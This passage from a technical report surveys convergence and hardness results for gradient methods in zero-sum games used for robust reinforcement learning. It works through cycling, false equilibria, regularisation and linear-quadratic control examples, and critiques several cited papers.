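Anagnostides and colleagues also study games in which swapping the players' choices reverses the sign of the return. They prove that finding a stationary point with equal choices is PPAD-complete in these games, even when the return is quadratic. If both players start at the same point and use the same algorithm, their choices stay equal, so no algorithm used this way can always converge quickly unless PPAD = P. Robust reinforcement learning rarely has this symmetry, because the protagonist and the adversary usually control different things.

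### What this means for robust reinforcement learning

Some robust reinforcement learning tasks are exactly these hard problems. If a task has one step, the protagonist and the adversary each output d numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is one of the quadratic polynomials above, then J is that polynomial. So unless PPAD = P, no training method can efficiently find a stationary point for every quadratic reward, let alone every smooth one.

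Tasks with finitely many states and actions can be much easier if the players set their action probabilities directly. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, by Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, studies a team of agents against one adversary over many steps. The objective is nonconvex-nonconcave, yet their algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), the number of states and the total number of actions. The algorithm uses the adversary's occupancy measure, in which the return is linear. The available occupancy measures depend on the team's policy, so the game has coupled constraints, but its structure still makes it tractable.

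Deep networks fall between these cases. They can destroy the structure that Kalogiannis and colleagues use, but a walking robot's reward is unlikely to encode a logic circuit. Bernasconi and Castiglioni present computational hardness as a fundamental reason why networks are hard to train against each other. But a worst-case theorem cannot show that hardness caused any particular failure, and gradient descent-ascent can cycle even in matching pennies, whose equilibrium is trivial to compute.

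Finding a stationary point would not guarantee a robust policy either. In the game J = −(θ − ω)², the pair (0, 0) is stationary and has the highest possible return, 0. But deploying θ = 0 guarantees the protagonist only −1, because the adversary can move to ω = 1. Deploying θ = ½ guarantees −¼.

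## What do gradient methods do when a pure equilibrium is missing or hard to reach?

Gradient methods can circle forever, settle at a local equilibrium, or settle where one player is making its worst available choice. The existence of a pure equilibrium does not determine which of these happens. All three outcomes occur in games where each player chooses a single number.

### Gradient descent-ascent and extragradient

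Gradient descent-ascent moves both players a short way along their own gradients. With step size η, the update is

θ_new = θ + η ∇_θ J(θ, ω)
ω_new = ω − η ∇_ω J(θ, ω).

Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, uses the same formula to compute a trial point (θ̂, ω̂). It then goes back to (θ, ω) and takes the real step with the gradients from the trial point:

θ_new = θ + η ∇_θ J(θ̂, ω̂)
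ω_new = ω − η ∇_ω J(θ̂, ω̂).

Each player thus reacts to where its opponent is heading.

Take J = θω, which is matching pennies with θ = 2x − 1 and ω = 2y − 1, where x and y are the probabilities of heads. Ignore the limits on θ and ω for now. The equilibrium is (0, 0). Gradient descent-ascent gives θ_new = θ + ηω and ω_new = ω − ηθ. When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

θ_new² + ω_new² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ω²).

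Each step runs along the tangent to a circle around (0, 0), so it ends outside that circle and takes the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. Using different step sizes for the two players does not help, because (0, 0) is unstable for every pair of positive constant step sizes, as Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) point out in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*.

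For extragradient, the trial point is (θ + ηω, ω − ηθ), and the real step is

θ_new = (1 − η²)θ + ηω
ω_new = (1 − η²)ω − ηθ.

This multiplies θ² + ω² by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1. The players spiral in, and 100 steps with η = 0.1 shorten their distance from the origin by about 39%. In a third variant, the players move in turn, so the adversary responds to the protagonist's new value. This keeps θ² + ω² + ηθω constant, so for small η the players go round an ellipse without converging.

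As η shrinks towards zero, all three methods follow the same continuous flow,

dθ/dt = ∇_θ J, dω/dt = −∇_ω J,

which for J = θω is a circle. Both spirals are therefore side effects of taking finite steps. If the steps shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum, each spiral stops at some distance from (0, 0), and extragradient does not reach the equilibrium either.

### A game without a pure equilibrium

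The shift game has the return J = (0.9a + 0.1b)², where a and b are between −1 and 1. It has no pure equilibrium, and if the players take turns choosing their best replies, they cycle through four pairs of actions.

| Who has just moved | a | b | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | 0.64 |
| Protagonist | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Adversary | −1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Protagonist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversary | 1 | −1 | 0.64 |

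Let u = 0.9a + 0.1b be the executed action. The slope of the return is 1.8u in a and 0.2u in b. If u is positive, a gradient step of size η raises a by 1.8ηu and lowers b by 0.2ηu, so u rises by 1.6ηu. Projected gradient steps, which move any value that leaves the range back to the nearest permitted one, therefore raise a to 1. After that, u is at least 0.8 for any b, so the adversary keeps lowering b until it reaches −1. Every start with positive u ends at (a, b) = (1, −1), and every start with negative u ends at (−1, 1). If u is exactly 0 at the start, a and b don't change.

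The pair (1, −1) is the local equilibrium described earlier. Switching to a = −1 would raise the protagonist's return from 0.64 to 1, but following the gradient does not lead there, because the return falls at first as a decreases and does not exceed 0.64 until a drops below about −0.78. Staying at a = 1 does not weaken a deployed policy, since no other single action guarantees a higher return.

Noise in the gradients may not dislodge the players from this corner. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that the local equilibria that survive every sufficiently small change in the players' gradients are exactly the corners where every slope presses a player strictly against its limits, as the slopes of 1.44 and 0.16 do at (1, −1). The paper also studies follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of methods in which each player adds up all its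 past gradients and chooses the permitted point that best fits the total, with a penalty that keeps its choices from jumping about. With a small constant step and a nearby start, these methods converge to such a corner with high probability even if the gradients are noisy. They can therefore settle at (1, −1) even though that game has no pure equilibrium. If the noise never fades, however, they cannot converge to an equilibrium away from the edges, such as (0, 0) in J = θω.

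### A game whose equilibrium the gradients miss

Kamalaruban and colleagues study J = θ²ω² − θω with θ and ω between −2 and 2. The pair (0, 0) is an equilibrium with value 0, because J is 0 whenever either variable is 0. Both gradients also vanish along the curve θω = ½, where J = −¼. Because J is convex in θ, the protagonist's choice of θ on this curve gives the lowest return for any fixed ω other than 0, and any change in θ would raise it.

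The continuous flow is

dθ/dt = −ω(1 − 2θω)
dω/dt = θ(1 − 2θω).

The squared distance from the equilibrium does not change:

d(θ² + ω²)/dt = −2θω(1 − 2θω) + 2θω(1 − 2θω) = 0.

So the players stay on a circle of some radius r around (0, 0). If we write θ = r cos φ and ω = r sin φ, then 2θω = r² sin 2φ, and the angle changes at the rate

dφ/dt = 1 − r² sin 2φ.

If r² is below 1, this rate is always positive and the players circle the equilibrium forever. One lap takes 2π/√(1 − r⁴) units of time, so laps near the unit circle are very slow.

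If r² is above 1, the rate is zero at the four points where the circle crosses θω = ½. The two crossings where |θ| > |ω| attract nearby starts, and the other two repel them, so almost every start ends on a false solution. For example, a run that starts at (1.2, 0) with a return of 0 ends near (1.11, 0.45) with a return of −0.25. At r² = 1 the attracting and repelling points merge, and every start still ends on the curve. The limits at −2 and 2 do not help the players, because every point on the edge of the square is at least 2 away from (0, 0).

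In Theorem 1, Kamalaruban and colleagues state that the flow converges to a false solution if it starts with θω above ½. This agrees with the calculation, because r² is at least 2θω, so these starts have r² above 1. The condition is narrower than necessary, since the run from (1.2, 0) also converges to a false solution but starts with θω = 0. They add that the flow converges to the equilibrium from all other starts. This is wrong, because θ² + ω² is constant along the flow, as they derive in their own proof, so the flow cannot reach (0, 0) from any other point.

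Finite steps have the same effect here as for J = θω. Gradient descent-ascent multiplies r² by 1 + η²(1 − 2θω)² at each step, so a run that starts inside the unit circle drifts outwards and ends on a false solution. From r = ½ with η = 0.1, this takes a few hundred steps. Extragradient with small constant steps shrinks r² by nearly the same proportion, so it reaches the equilibrium from inside the unit circle. This fits the plots of Kamalaruban and colleagues, who use η = 0.1 and find that extragradient tends to do better from nearby starts. Their remark about convergence holds for extragradient with constant steps from inside the unit circle, but not for the flow they analyse.

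They also argue that the chance of successful training falls exponentially with the number of non-convex directions, because a run has to start close enough to the equilibrium in each one. The unit circle covers about 20% of the square in which θ and ω can start. With ten independent copies of the game, fewer than one random start in ten million would put all ten pairs inside their circles. But this calculation assumes the directions are independent, whereas the weights of a neural network interact.

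Reversing the sign of the objective produces a more deceptive failure. With J = θω − θ²ω², the equilibrium is still (0, 0) with value 0, but the false solutions now have a return of +¼, and the adversary makes its worst choice there. One of them, (½, 1), attracts nearby starting points. A developer would see training converge to a return above the equilibrium value, but θ = ½ guarantees only −2 because the adversary can move to ω = −2, whereas θ = 0 guarantees 0.

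### Newton steps

Practical optimisers adapt their step sizes, and Kamalaruban and colleagues ask whether exact information about curvature would help. Their Theorem 2 divides each player's gradient by its second derivative, as Newton's method does. For both objectives, this gives

dθ/dt = θ − 1/(2ω)
dω/dt = −ω + 1/(2θ).

The product θω then changes at the rate θω − ½ − θω + ½ = 0, so it keeps its initial value, and a run that starts with θω different from 0 cannot reach (0, 0). A run that starts on the curve θω = ½ stays at its starting point. A run that starts with θω = 1 moves along a hyperbola, with θ growing and ω shrinking, until it reaches the edge of the square.

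The theorem does not show how common adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp behave. These optimisers scale their steps by the size of recent gradients, which is at best a rough substitute for the second derivative. Kamalaruban and colleagues use noisy sampling to escape the false solutions.

### Stable points that are not equilibria

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) explain in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that gradient methods can cycle because the combined movement of two players is generally not the gradient of any function.

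They prove one reassuring result for zero-sum games. Suppose that at a stationary point J curves strictly downwards in θ and strictly upwards in ω, which makes the point a local equilibrium. The flow then converges to it from every nearby start. To see why, let p and q be the players' small displacements from the point. For one variable each, half the squared distance p² + q² changes at the rate

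J_θθ p² − J_ωω q²,

where J_θθ and J_ωω are the second derivatives. The interaction between the players cancels because what helps one hurts the other. Since J_θθ is negative and J_ωω is positive, the distance shrinks. In J = θω both second derivatives are 0, so the distance stays the same.

The converse fails. Mazumdar and colleagues construct a whole family of quadratic games in which the flow converges to a point that is not even a local equilibrium. One member of the family, in this report's notation, is

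J = −θ² − 2θω − ½ω².

The flow spirals into (0, 0). But J(0, ω) = −½ω², so ω = 0 is the adversary's worst choice against θ = 0. The adversary's gradient pushes ω away from 0, but the protagonist's responses pull the pair back more strongly. If both variables must lie between −1 and 1, training ends with a return of 0, while an adversary facing a fixed θ = 0 could lower it to −½. The convergence of both players therefore does not prove that the adversary has found its best attack.

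### Cycles that attract

The circles in J = θω are fragile, because a small change to the game can turn them into inward or outward spirals. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that some games have a cycle that pulls in runs from both sides. With their maximiser as the protagonist, one of these games is

J = θω + ε(½θ² − ¼θ⁴),

where ε is small and positive. Half the squared distance from (0, 0) changes at the rate ε(θ² − θ⁴). On a circle of radius r, the average of θ² is r²/2 and the average of θ⁴ is 3r⁴/8. Small circles therefore grow and large ones shrink, and the two effects balance at r² = 4/3, or a radius of about 1.15.

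This game has no pure equilibrium. The max-min value is 0, which the protagonist guarantees with θ = 0, and the min-max value is ε/4, which the adversary guarantees with ω = 0. With ε = 0.01, the gap between these values is only 0.0025, but the cycle is as wide as for any other small ε. The cycling occurs even though the return is linear in ω.

The return that the protagonist can guarantee depends on when training stops. If the adversary can choose any ω between −2 and 2, the worst-case return ranges over one lap from 0, when θ passes through 0, to about −2.3, when θ is furthest from 0.

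Hsieh and colleagues prove that changing the update rule rarely helps in such a game. Their theory covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and the optimistic gradient method, which reuses an earlier gradient to avoid a second evaluation. It also covers versions in which the players take turns or one takes several steps for each step of the other. With suitably shrinking steps, all of these methods eventually track the same flow. If a run starts near an attracting cycle and its steps are small enough, it converges to the cycle with probability as close to 1 as desired. Extragradient then loses the advantage it has on J = θω.

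Step size still affects where extragradient ends up. In the game above, a calculation near (0, 0) shows that the method's inward drift outweighs the outward push if its constant step is larger than about ε. Extragradient can then stop at (0, 0), which is stationary but not an equilibrium, because the protagonist would gain by moving away.

In Hsieh and colleagues' second example, x minimises and y maximises Φ(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6. A stable stationary point lies near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs that approach from outside. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as a desirable solution that existing algorithms are very unlikely to find. However, it is not a local equilibrium, because the second derivative in y is about +0.37 there and the maximiser gains by moving in either direction.

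In their experiments, several second-order methods and adaptive methods such as Adam also failed on these two games. Averaging all the points visited during training made the result converge, but to points that were not even stationary. They left open whether such cycles occur when training large networks, and they did not present cycles as the main cause of failed training.

### Attempts to escape

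Later methods avoid some of these cycles, usually under extra assumptions. *Escaping limit cycles* (Pethick, Latafat and colleagues, 2023) gives an extragradient method with adaptive steps that converges from any starting point if the game satisfies the weak Minty condition. Roughly, the game must have a solution that the players' combined gradient step never points away from too strongly. The paper includes examples that satisfy this condition but make many existing methods provably cycle.

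The game J = θ²ω² − θω satisfies this condition, because its flow is always perpendicular to the line from (0, 0) to the current point. But under this condition, methods converge to a stationary point, which may be one of the false solutions on θω = ½. A method that escapes cycles can therefore still miss the equilibrium in this game.

*Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) tests a smoothed version of gradient descent-ascent on four standard examples that violate the usual conditions for convergence, including the weak Minty condition. The method converged on all four, which no earlier first-order method had done. This is encouraging, but the examples are small and do not show how the method behaves on a neural network.

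Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, propose a method for avoiding false solutions called local symplectic surgery. It uses the structure of the game to change the update so that local equilibria are the only stationary points that attract it. They tested it on a toy game and on a small generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations of real data and another is trained to detect them. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and in a game without a local equilibrium it has no attracting stationary point to converge to.

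*STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that is guaranteed to converge to a local min-max equilibrium for smooth objectives. The method uses second derivatives and starts at a particular point that is easy to find. It then follows a path whose topology prevents it from looping back, rather than steadily reducing some measure of error. The hardness results in the previous section still apply, so the path can be extremely long unless PPAD = P.

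Gradient methods also face a limit that unlimited computing power would not remove. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quadratic zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The game's stationary points form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. The paper proves that no continuous deterministic method can keep every stationary point fixed and also make the whole set a stable attractor from every starting point. Such a method would have to press a disc stretched across the loop onto its rim without tearing the disc, which is impossible. The result covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and methods with momentum, and it still holds if the game changes slightly.

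Random or discontinuous methods are exempt, as are methods that aim for only some of the stationary points. Hu and Simchi-Levi use both exemptions. At each step, their algorithm computes a gradient update and then tries a random nearby choice for the adversary. It switches to that choice if the return falls by more than a set margin. This test can detect when the adversary is at a local maximum of the return, where the gradient is 0. The algorithm also restarts from new points when its attempts keep failing.

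Their target is a calm local minimax point. In this report's terms, the adversary makes its best local reply at such a point, and if the protagonist moves slightly, the adversary can bring the return to its original level or lower with a move of proportional size. The point is a local solution for a protagonist that commits first, but it need not be a local equilibrium. For example, in J = θ² − 2θω, the protagonist gains by leaving (0, 0) if the adversary stays at 0, but the reply ω = θ/2 brings the return back to 0.

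Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that their algorithm converges to such a point with probability 1 from any start that is not stationary. The proof assumes that the objective has bounded curvature, that at least one such point exists, and that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every stationary point. The objective J = θ²ω² − θω violates the last condition because its false solutions form a continuous curve, and the matrix is singular everywhere on that curve.

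## Where do gradient methods reach an equilibrium despite non-convexity?

Gradient methods provably reach an equilibrium in several non-convex games, including Markov games in which each player sets its action probabilities separately in every state, and games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The proofs have to rule out two failures from the previous section, stationary points that are not equilibria and endless cycles. Two-sided gradient dominance rules out the first. Ruling out cycles requires an additional measure, such as updating the protagonist more slowly, penalizing the policies or choosing a suitable starting point.

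### Two-sided gradient dominance

A game has two-sided gradient dominance if some constant c satisfies, for every pair (θ, ω),

max_θ′ J(θ′, ω) − J(θ, ω) ≤ c · max_θ′ ∇_θ J(θ, ω) · (θ′ − θ), and
J(θ, ω) − min_ω′ J(θ, ω′) ≤ c · max_ω′ [−∇_ω J(θ, ω) · (ω′ − ω)].

The left sides are the most each player could gain by changing only its own choice. The right sides are c times the gain estimated from the slopes at the current point. At a stationary point the estimated gains are zero, so the actual gains are zero too, and the point is an equilibrium. If J is smooth and the players choose from compact convex sets, a stationary point always exists, so dominance also guarantees a pure equilibrium.

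A return J that is concave in θ and convex in ω satisfies both conditions with c = 1, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. Dominance is a weaker requirement because it allows J to be non-concave in θ and non-convex in ω, provided that J is never flat for a player that could still improve.

Whether gradient dominance holds depends on where episodes start. Suppose a wrong first action ends a two-step task, so that the return is J = p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing the right action at each step. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, even though the maximum return is 1, because improving either action alone doesn't raise the return. If one episode in ten starts at the second step instead, the return becomes 0.9p₁p₂ + 0.1p₂. Its slope in p₂ is then never below 0.1, and dominance holds with c = 10.

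In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions satisfy a two-sided gradient dominance condition, up to a small error from exploration. The constant in this condition depends on how much more often a best response visits a state than episodes start there.

### One slow player

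Daskalakis and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradients find an equilibrium if one player learns much more slowly than the other. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, estimates its gradient from finished episodes, and sometimes takes a random action to explore. In robust learning, the protagonist should be the slower learner.

To see why this works, suppose the adversary always plays a best reply ω to the current θ. The protagonist then climbs the worst-case return Φ. Where Φ is smooth, its slope is the slope of J in θ against ω. Once that slope is nearly zero, dominance makes θ nearly a best reply to ω, so that

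Φ(θ) = J(θ, ω) ≥ max_θ′ J(θ′, ω) − error ≥ min-max value − error.

No policy can guarantee more than the min-max value, so θ is nearly optimal.

Φ has kinks where the adversary's best reply jumps, so the proof uses the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of Φ whose value at θ is the largest Φ(θ′) − ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ) over all θ′. The adversary takes gradient steps instead of playing an exact best reply, but because the protagonist hardly moves in the meantime, the adversary's dominance condition keeps it close to a best reply on average.

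For a target error ε, the theorem uses steps of order ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε⁶ for the fast player, the adversary. With ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the adversary's steps are about 30,000 times larger. The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the mismatch in state visits, and the inverse of the smallest stopping probability.

The theorem bounds the expected shortfall in worst-case return by ε for a protagonist policy drawn at random from all those visited during training. It does not cover the last policy or the adversary's policies. It also does not cover a policy made by averaging action probabilities, because the return is not concave in those probabilities.

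The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, a form of gradient dominance, bounds each player's possible gain by a constant times its squared gradient. This alone does not stop two players who update at the same rate from cycling. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a smooth game on a square that satisfies the condition for both players and whose only stationary point is an equilibrium. Runs that start close to the equilibrium spiral into it, but the continuous flow circles it forever from a region of starting points further out. This can happen even if the objective is strongly convex for the minimising player.

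Extragradient might remove the need for the players to learn at different speeds. Daskalakis and colleagues tried it on games with one state in which the chance of stopping depends on both players' actions. The usual convergence proof requires that the players' combined step never points away from the equilibrium, and some of these games violate that condition. Extragradient still converged in their experiments, but they left a proof as an open problem.

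### Dominance with network weights

Daskalakis and colleagues' proof assumes that a player can change its behaviour in one state without affecting its behaviour in the others. Shared weights break this assumption. In the two-corridor game, for example, the robot turns left with the same probability p at every junction. If the adversary picks each corridor half the time, the return is ½p² + ½(1 − p)². At p = ½ the slope is zero and the return is ¼, but always turning left would earn ½. The adversary's slope is also zero, so the pair of strategies is stationary although the game has no equilibrium in such policies.

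Saturation is another problem. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the gradient with respect to the network's outputs multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A logistic unit with weight 10 has a slope of only about 0.00005, so the gradient can be almost zero even when a large gain is possible.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) identifies conditions under which neither problem occurs. Two networks, each with one hidden layer, produce outputs for a fixed set of data points. The game's objective, as a function of those outputs, is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights, alternating gradient descent-ascent reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The proof shows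 that the weights move only a short distance, so the Jacobians stay well away from singular.

The required network width grows with the cube of n, so doubling the data requires networks eight times as wide. The result also does not cover tasks with many steps. It assumes an objective that couples the two players' outputs only through products of one output from each, but the return of a multi-step task contains products of the same player's outputs in different states.

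### Entropy and KL penalties

The circles in matching pennies disappear if each player gets a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy that shows heads with probability x is −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½. Add τ times the protagonist's entropy to the return and subtract τ times the adversary's. If p and q are the small distances of the two players' probabilities from ½, the return is approximately

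4pq − 2τp² + 2τq².

Under the gradient flow, the distance from the equilibrium now shrinks in proportion to e^(−4τt), where without the bonus it would stay constant.

Entropy also removes ties by making each player's best reply in a single step unique. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) show in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the whole regularized game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ > 0, if episodes can start in every state.

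The price is a bias towards randomness. If one action pays 1 and the other 0, the regularised policy picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)). It loses 12% of the reward at τ = 0.5 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.1. In a discounted game with |A| actions for the protagonist and |B| for the adversary, the protagonist's regularised equilibrium policy guarantees at most

τ(log|A| + log|B|)/(1 − γ)

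less than the best possible policy. With four actions each, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, that is about 2.8 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues state one of their bounds on the equilibrium value without the factor 1/(1 − γ), but the entropy bonus accumulates over time just as rewards do, so the factor belongs there.

For a fixed entropy weight τ, they prove that descent-ascent approaches the regularised equilibrium geometrically from a suitable start. To solve the original game, they shrink τ in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k counts the updates, and again give the protagonist the smaller steps. The last policy's error then falls at the same rate, so each additional correct digit takes 1,000 times as many updates. In a test with two states and two actions per player, the last policy oscillated at first and settled after about 10,000 updates, but it never settled without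 entropy regularisation.

Zeng and colleagues' proof assumes that the regularised equilibrium gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, however small τ becomes. Games with only a deterministic equilibrium violate this assumption, and Tessler and colleagues' takeover game can be one of them. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the assumption is unnecessary, since their method also converged in a game with a deterministic equilibrium. The proof also uses exact gradients and a separate softmax weight for every state and action, which is a more serious gap for neural policies.

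*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) removes the need for exact gradients. Two players learn from a single run of the game, each seeing only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. A penalty of −log of each action's probability keeps every action in use and fades as the value estimates improve. The error of the current policies falls like t^(−1/4) after t steps, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 10,000 times as much data, compared with more than a billion times as much for the best earlier result of this kind.

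Zhang's theorem requires that the players reach every state within a bounded expected time, whatever policies they use. A robot that stands still, for example, never reaches a staircase elsewhere in its environment, so most control tasks fail this condition even without neural networks.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that condition in a game where stock can only decrease. An adversary sees a firm's remaining stock and picks the next customer request, which the firm sees before responding. With natural policy gradients, which rescale each update so that rarely visited states count fully, the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium at a geometric rate, to within a distance that depends on the errors in the value estimates and updates. The proof again treats every state separately. With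 neural policies, the method earned on average 3.39% more than standard rules in one application and 71.25% more in another, against separately trained adversaries. These gains show that the policies are useful but do not establish convergence.

A penalty can also pull a policy towards a chosen reference policy instead of uniform randomness. This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026), such a penalty gives the estimated game at each step a unique equilibrium, and the last policy of a mirror-descent method converges to it.

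Penalties can even restore a saddle point that uncertainty has removed, as in the preference game for language models. Both policies in that game have KL penalties of weight τ, and uncertain preferences add products of the adversary's own variables. A product uv is not convex, but au² + uv + bv² is convex if a and b are positive and 4ab ≥ 1. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* uses this fact by replacing the hard limit ρ on how far the preferences can diverge from their estimate with a penalty of λ per unit of divergence. The protagonist picks λ from an interval that starts at λ_min. If τλ_min is at least ¼, the new game has a saddle point, and the average of the policies visited in training approaches it.

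The change can lower the guaranteed value by up to ρλ_min, unless a further assumption holds. In one of the paper's small experiments, τ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.2, so the condition requires λ_min to be at least 5. This makes the error bound 1, the full range of a win rate. That experiment solves the adversary's problem exactly instead, so it does not test the theorem. The language-model experiments do not test it either, because the theorem covers a finite list of answers per prompt and an average of policies, which averaging a network's weights would not produce.

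### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Linear-quadratic games are the standard model of robust control, the engineering field that designs controllers to withstand disturbances. In one dimension, the state x moves according to

x_new = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u is the protagonist's control and w the adversary's disturbance. Each step costs the protagonist Qx² + Ru² − Sw², with Q, R and S positive, and J is minus the total cost without discounting. Instead of facing a limit on its force, the adversary pays the price S. The general model replaces these numbers with vectors and matrices.

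A saddle point exists if disturbances are expensive enough. Suppose the cost of continuing from state x is Px². The players then face the one-step cost

Qx² + Ru² − Sw² + P(Ax + Bu + Cw)².

This is convex in u, and it is strictly concave in w exactly when S > C²P. Under that condition the step has a saddle point, and substituting it back gives the game Riccati equation

P = Q + A²P / [1 + (B²/R − C²/S)P].

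Under standard assumptions, a suitable positive solution P with S > C²P gives an equilibrium in which both players follow linear rules, u = −Kx and w = −Lx. In *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, Wu, Zhu and Su (2026) write a similar continuous-time equation directly in terms of the two policies, so their method does not need to estimate P.

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) gives an example with A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R = 1 and S = 2.0736. P is about 34 and C²P is about 0.76, which is less than S, so the condition holds. The equilibrium is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88. If S fell below about 0.83, no linear policy could keep the worst-case cost finite.

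While |A − BK − CL| is below 1, the state dies out and the total cost from x = 1 is

(Q + RK² − SL²) / [1 − (A − BK − CL)²].

This objective is neither convex in K nor concave in L, but every stationary point is an equilibrium under standard conditions. Training can still leave the region where the state decays to zero, and the cost is then no longer a usable objective. Zhang and colleagues show two ways this can happen with the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues.

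The first case begins with a poor starting policy. At K = −4.6 and L = 0, the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each step, so the policy looks safe. As the adversary raises L, that factor grows to 0.63 + 0.15L, and the cost rises from about 37 at L = 0 to about 103 at L = 2. The cost grows without bound as L approaches 2.47, where the state stops shrinking, so the adversary's problem has no solution and its gradient steps lead to instability.

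The protagonist has to start with a policy that is robustly stabilising. In one dimension, this means that |A − BK| is below 1 and that

(|C|/√S) · √(Q + RK²) / (1 − |A − BK|) < 1.

The left side is the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance when the disturbance and the system's response are weighted by their costs. The norm is 1.33 at K = −4.6. In this example, every K between about −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the system without an adversary, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stabilising.

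The second failure comes from the order of updates. Starting from the robustly stabilising K = −6.6, the adversary trains to its best reply, L = −2.56. The protagonist then trains against that fixed L. The protagonist's cost subtracts the penalty on the adversary's force, so the protagonist benefits from letting the state grow, which makes the adversary's fixed rule apply more force. At K = −3 the protagonist's cost is about −54, and it falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

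Zhang and colleagues analyse a different schedule, in which the adversary solves its problem fully after every protagonist step and the protagonist uses natural gradients with a small enough step size. They prove that if the first policy is robustly stabilising, all later ones are too, and they converge to the equilibrium with an error of order 1/N after N protagonist steps. In simulations, schedules that needed less computation usually converged from such a start too, although some with several adversary steps per round failed.

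They find a starting policy by lowering the H-infinity norm itself. In the example, they began at K = −4.6, reduced the norm to below 1, and then alternated single steps between the players, which converged quickly. An earlier paper by the same team, *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019), found that two of three policy-gradient methods for a related problem keep the norm below its limit without a step that enforces the limit. For systems with random noise, *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) proves that one player's policy updates remain stabilising if its first policy is stabilising and the system meets a detectability condition.

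These proofs assume linear dynamics and a linear policy, so neither the claim that every stationary point is an equilibrium nor the formula for a safe start carries over to a neural policy on a walking robot. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies the same game to a quadrotor drone, notes that the equivalence between H-infinity control and the saddle point is known only under special conditions such as linearity. Pinto and colleagues also limit the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so their protagonist cannot benefit from the adversary's penalties. But a strong adversary may still topple a robot that has barely learned to stand.

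### Soft policy iteration for the takeover game

In the takeover game, each player's best choice within a step does not depend on the other's. Tessler and colleagues use this separation in a method called soft policy iteration, which repeats three operations:

1. Compute the protagonist's best policy against the current adversary, which is an ordinary decision process.
2. Compute the action in each state that would hurt the protagonist most if the adversary took it once and both players then continued as before.
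3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards those actions.

Operation 2 also gives the policy that the adversary's gradient favours most, so the method is a form of gradient descent for the adversary.

With η = 1, each round multiplies the bound on the error in the value by γ, as in ordinary dynamic programming. When η < 1, a fraction 1 − η of the old error remains and the new policy contributes at most γη of it, so the factor is 1 − η + γη. For η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.999, and halving the bound takes about 700 rounds, compared with about 70 for η = 1. Tessler and colleagues expect the method to tolerate errors better with smaller moves, but do not prove it.

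Once the adversary's policy is optimal in every state, a protagonist policy that is a best reply from every state is also robust, because of the same separation. This fails in matching pennies, where always showing heads is a best reply to a fair coin but guarantees a payoff of only −1. In the shift game, the adversary's improvement step would require solving a small max-min problem in every state.

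A neural protagonist cannot carry out the first operation exactly, so Tessler and colleagues' deep version takes gradient steps instead. They leave open how the resulting errors accumulate. They warn that a small change in the adversary's policy can dramatically change the protagonist's best reply, so a network that closely approximated the old reply may be far from the new one.

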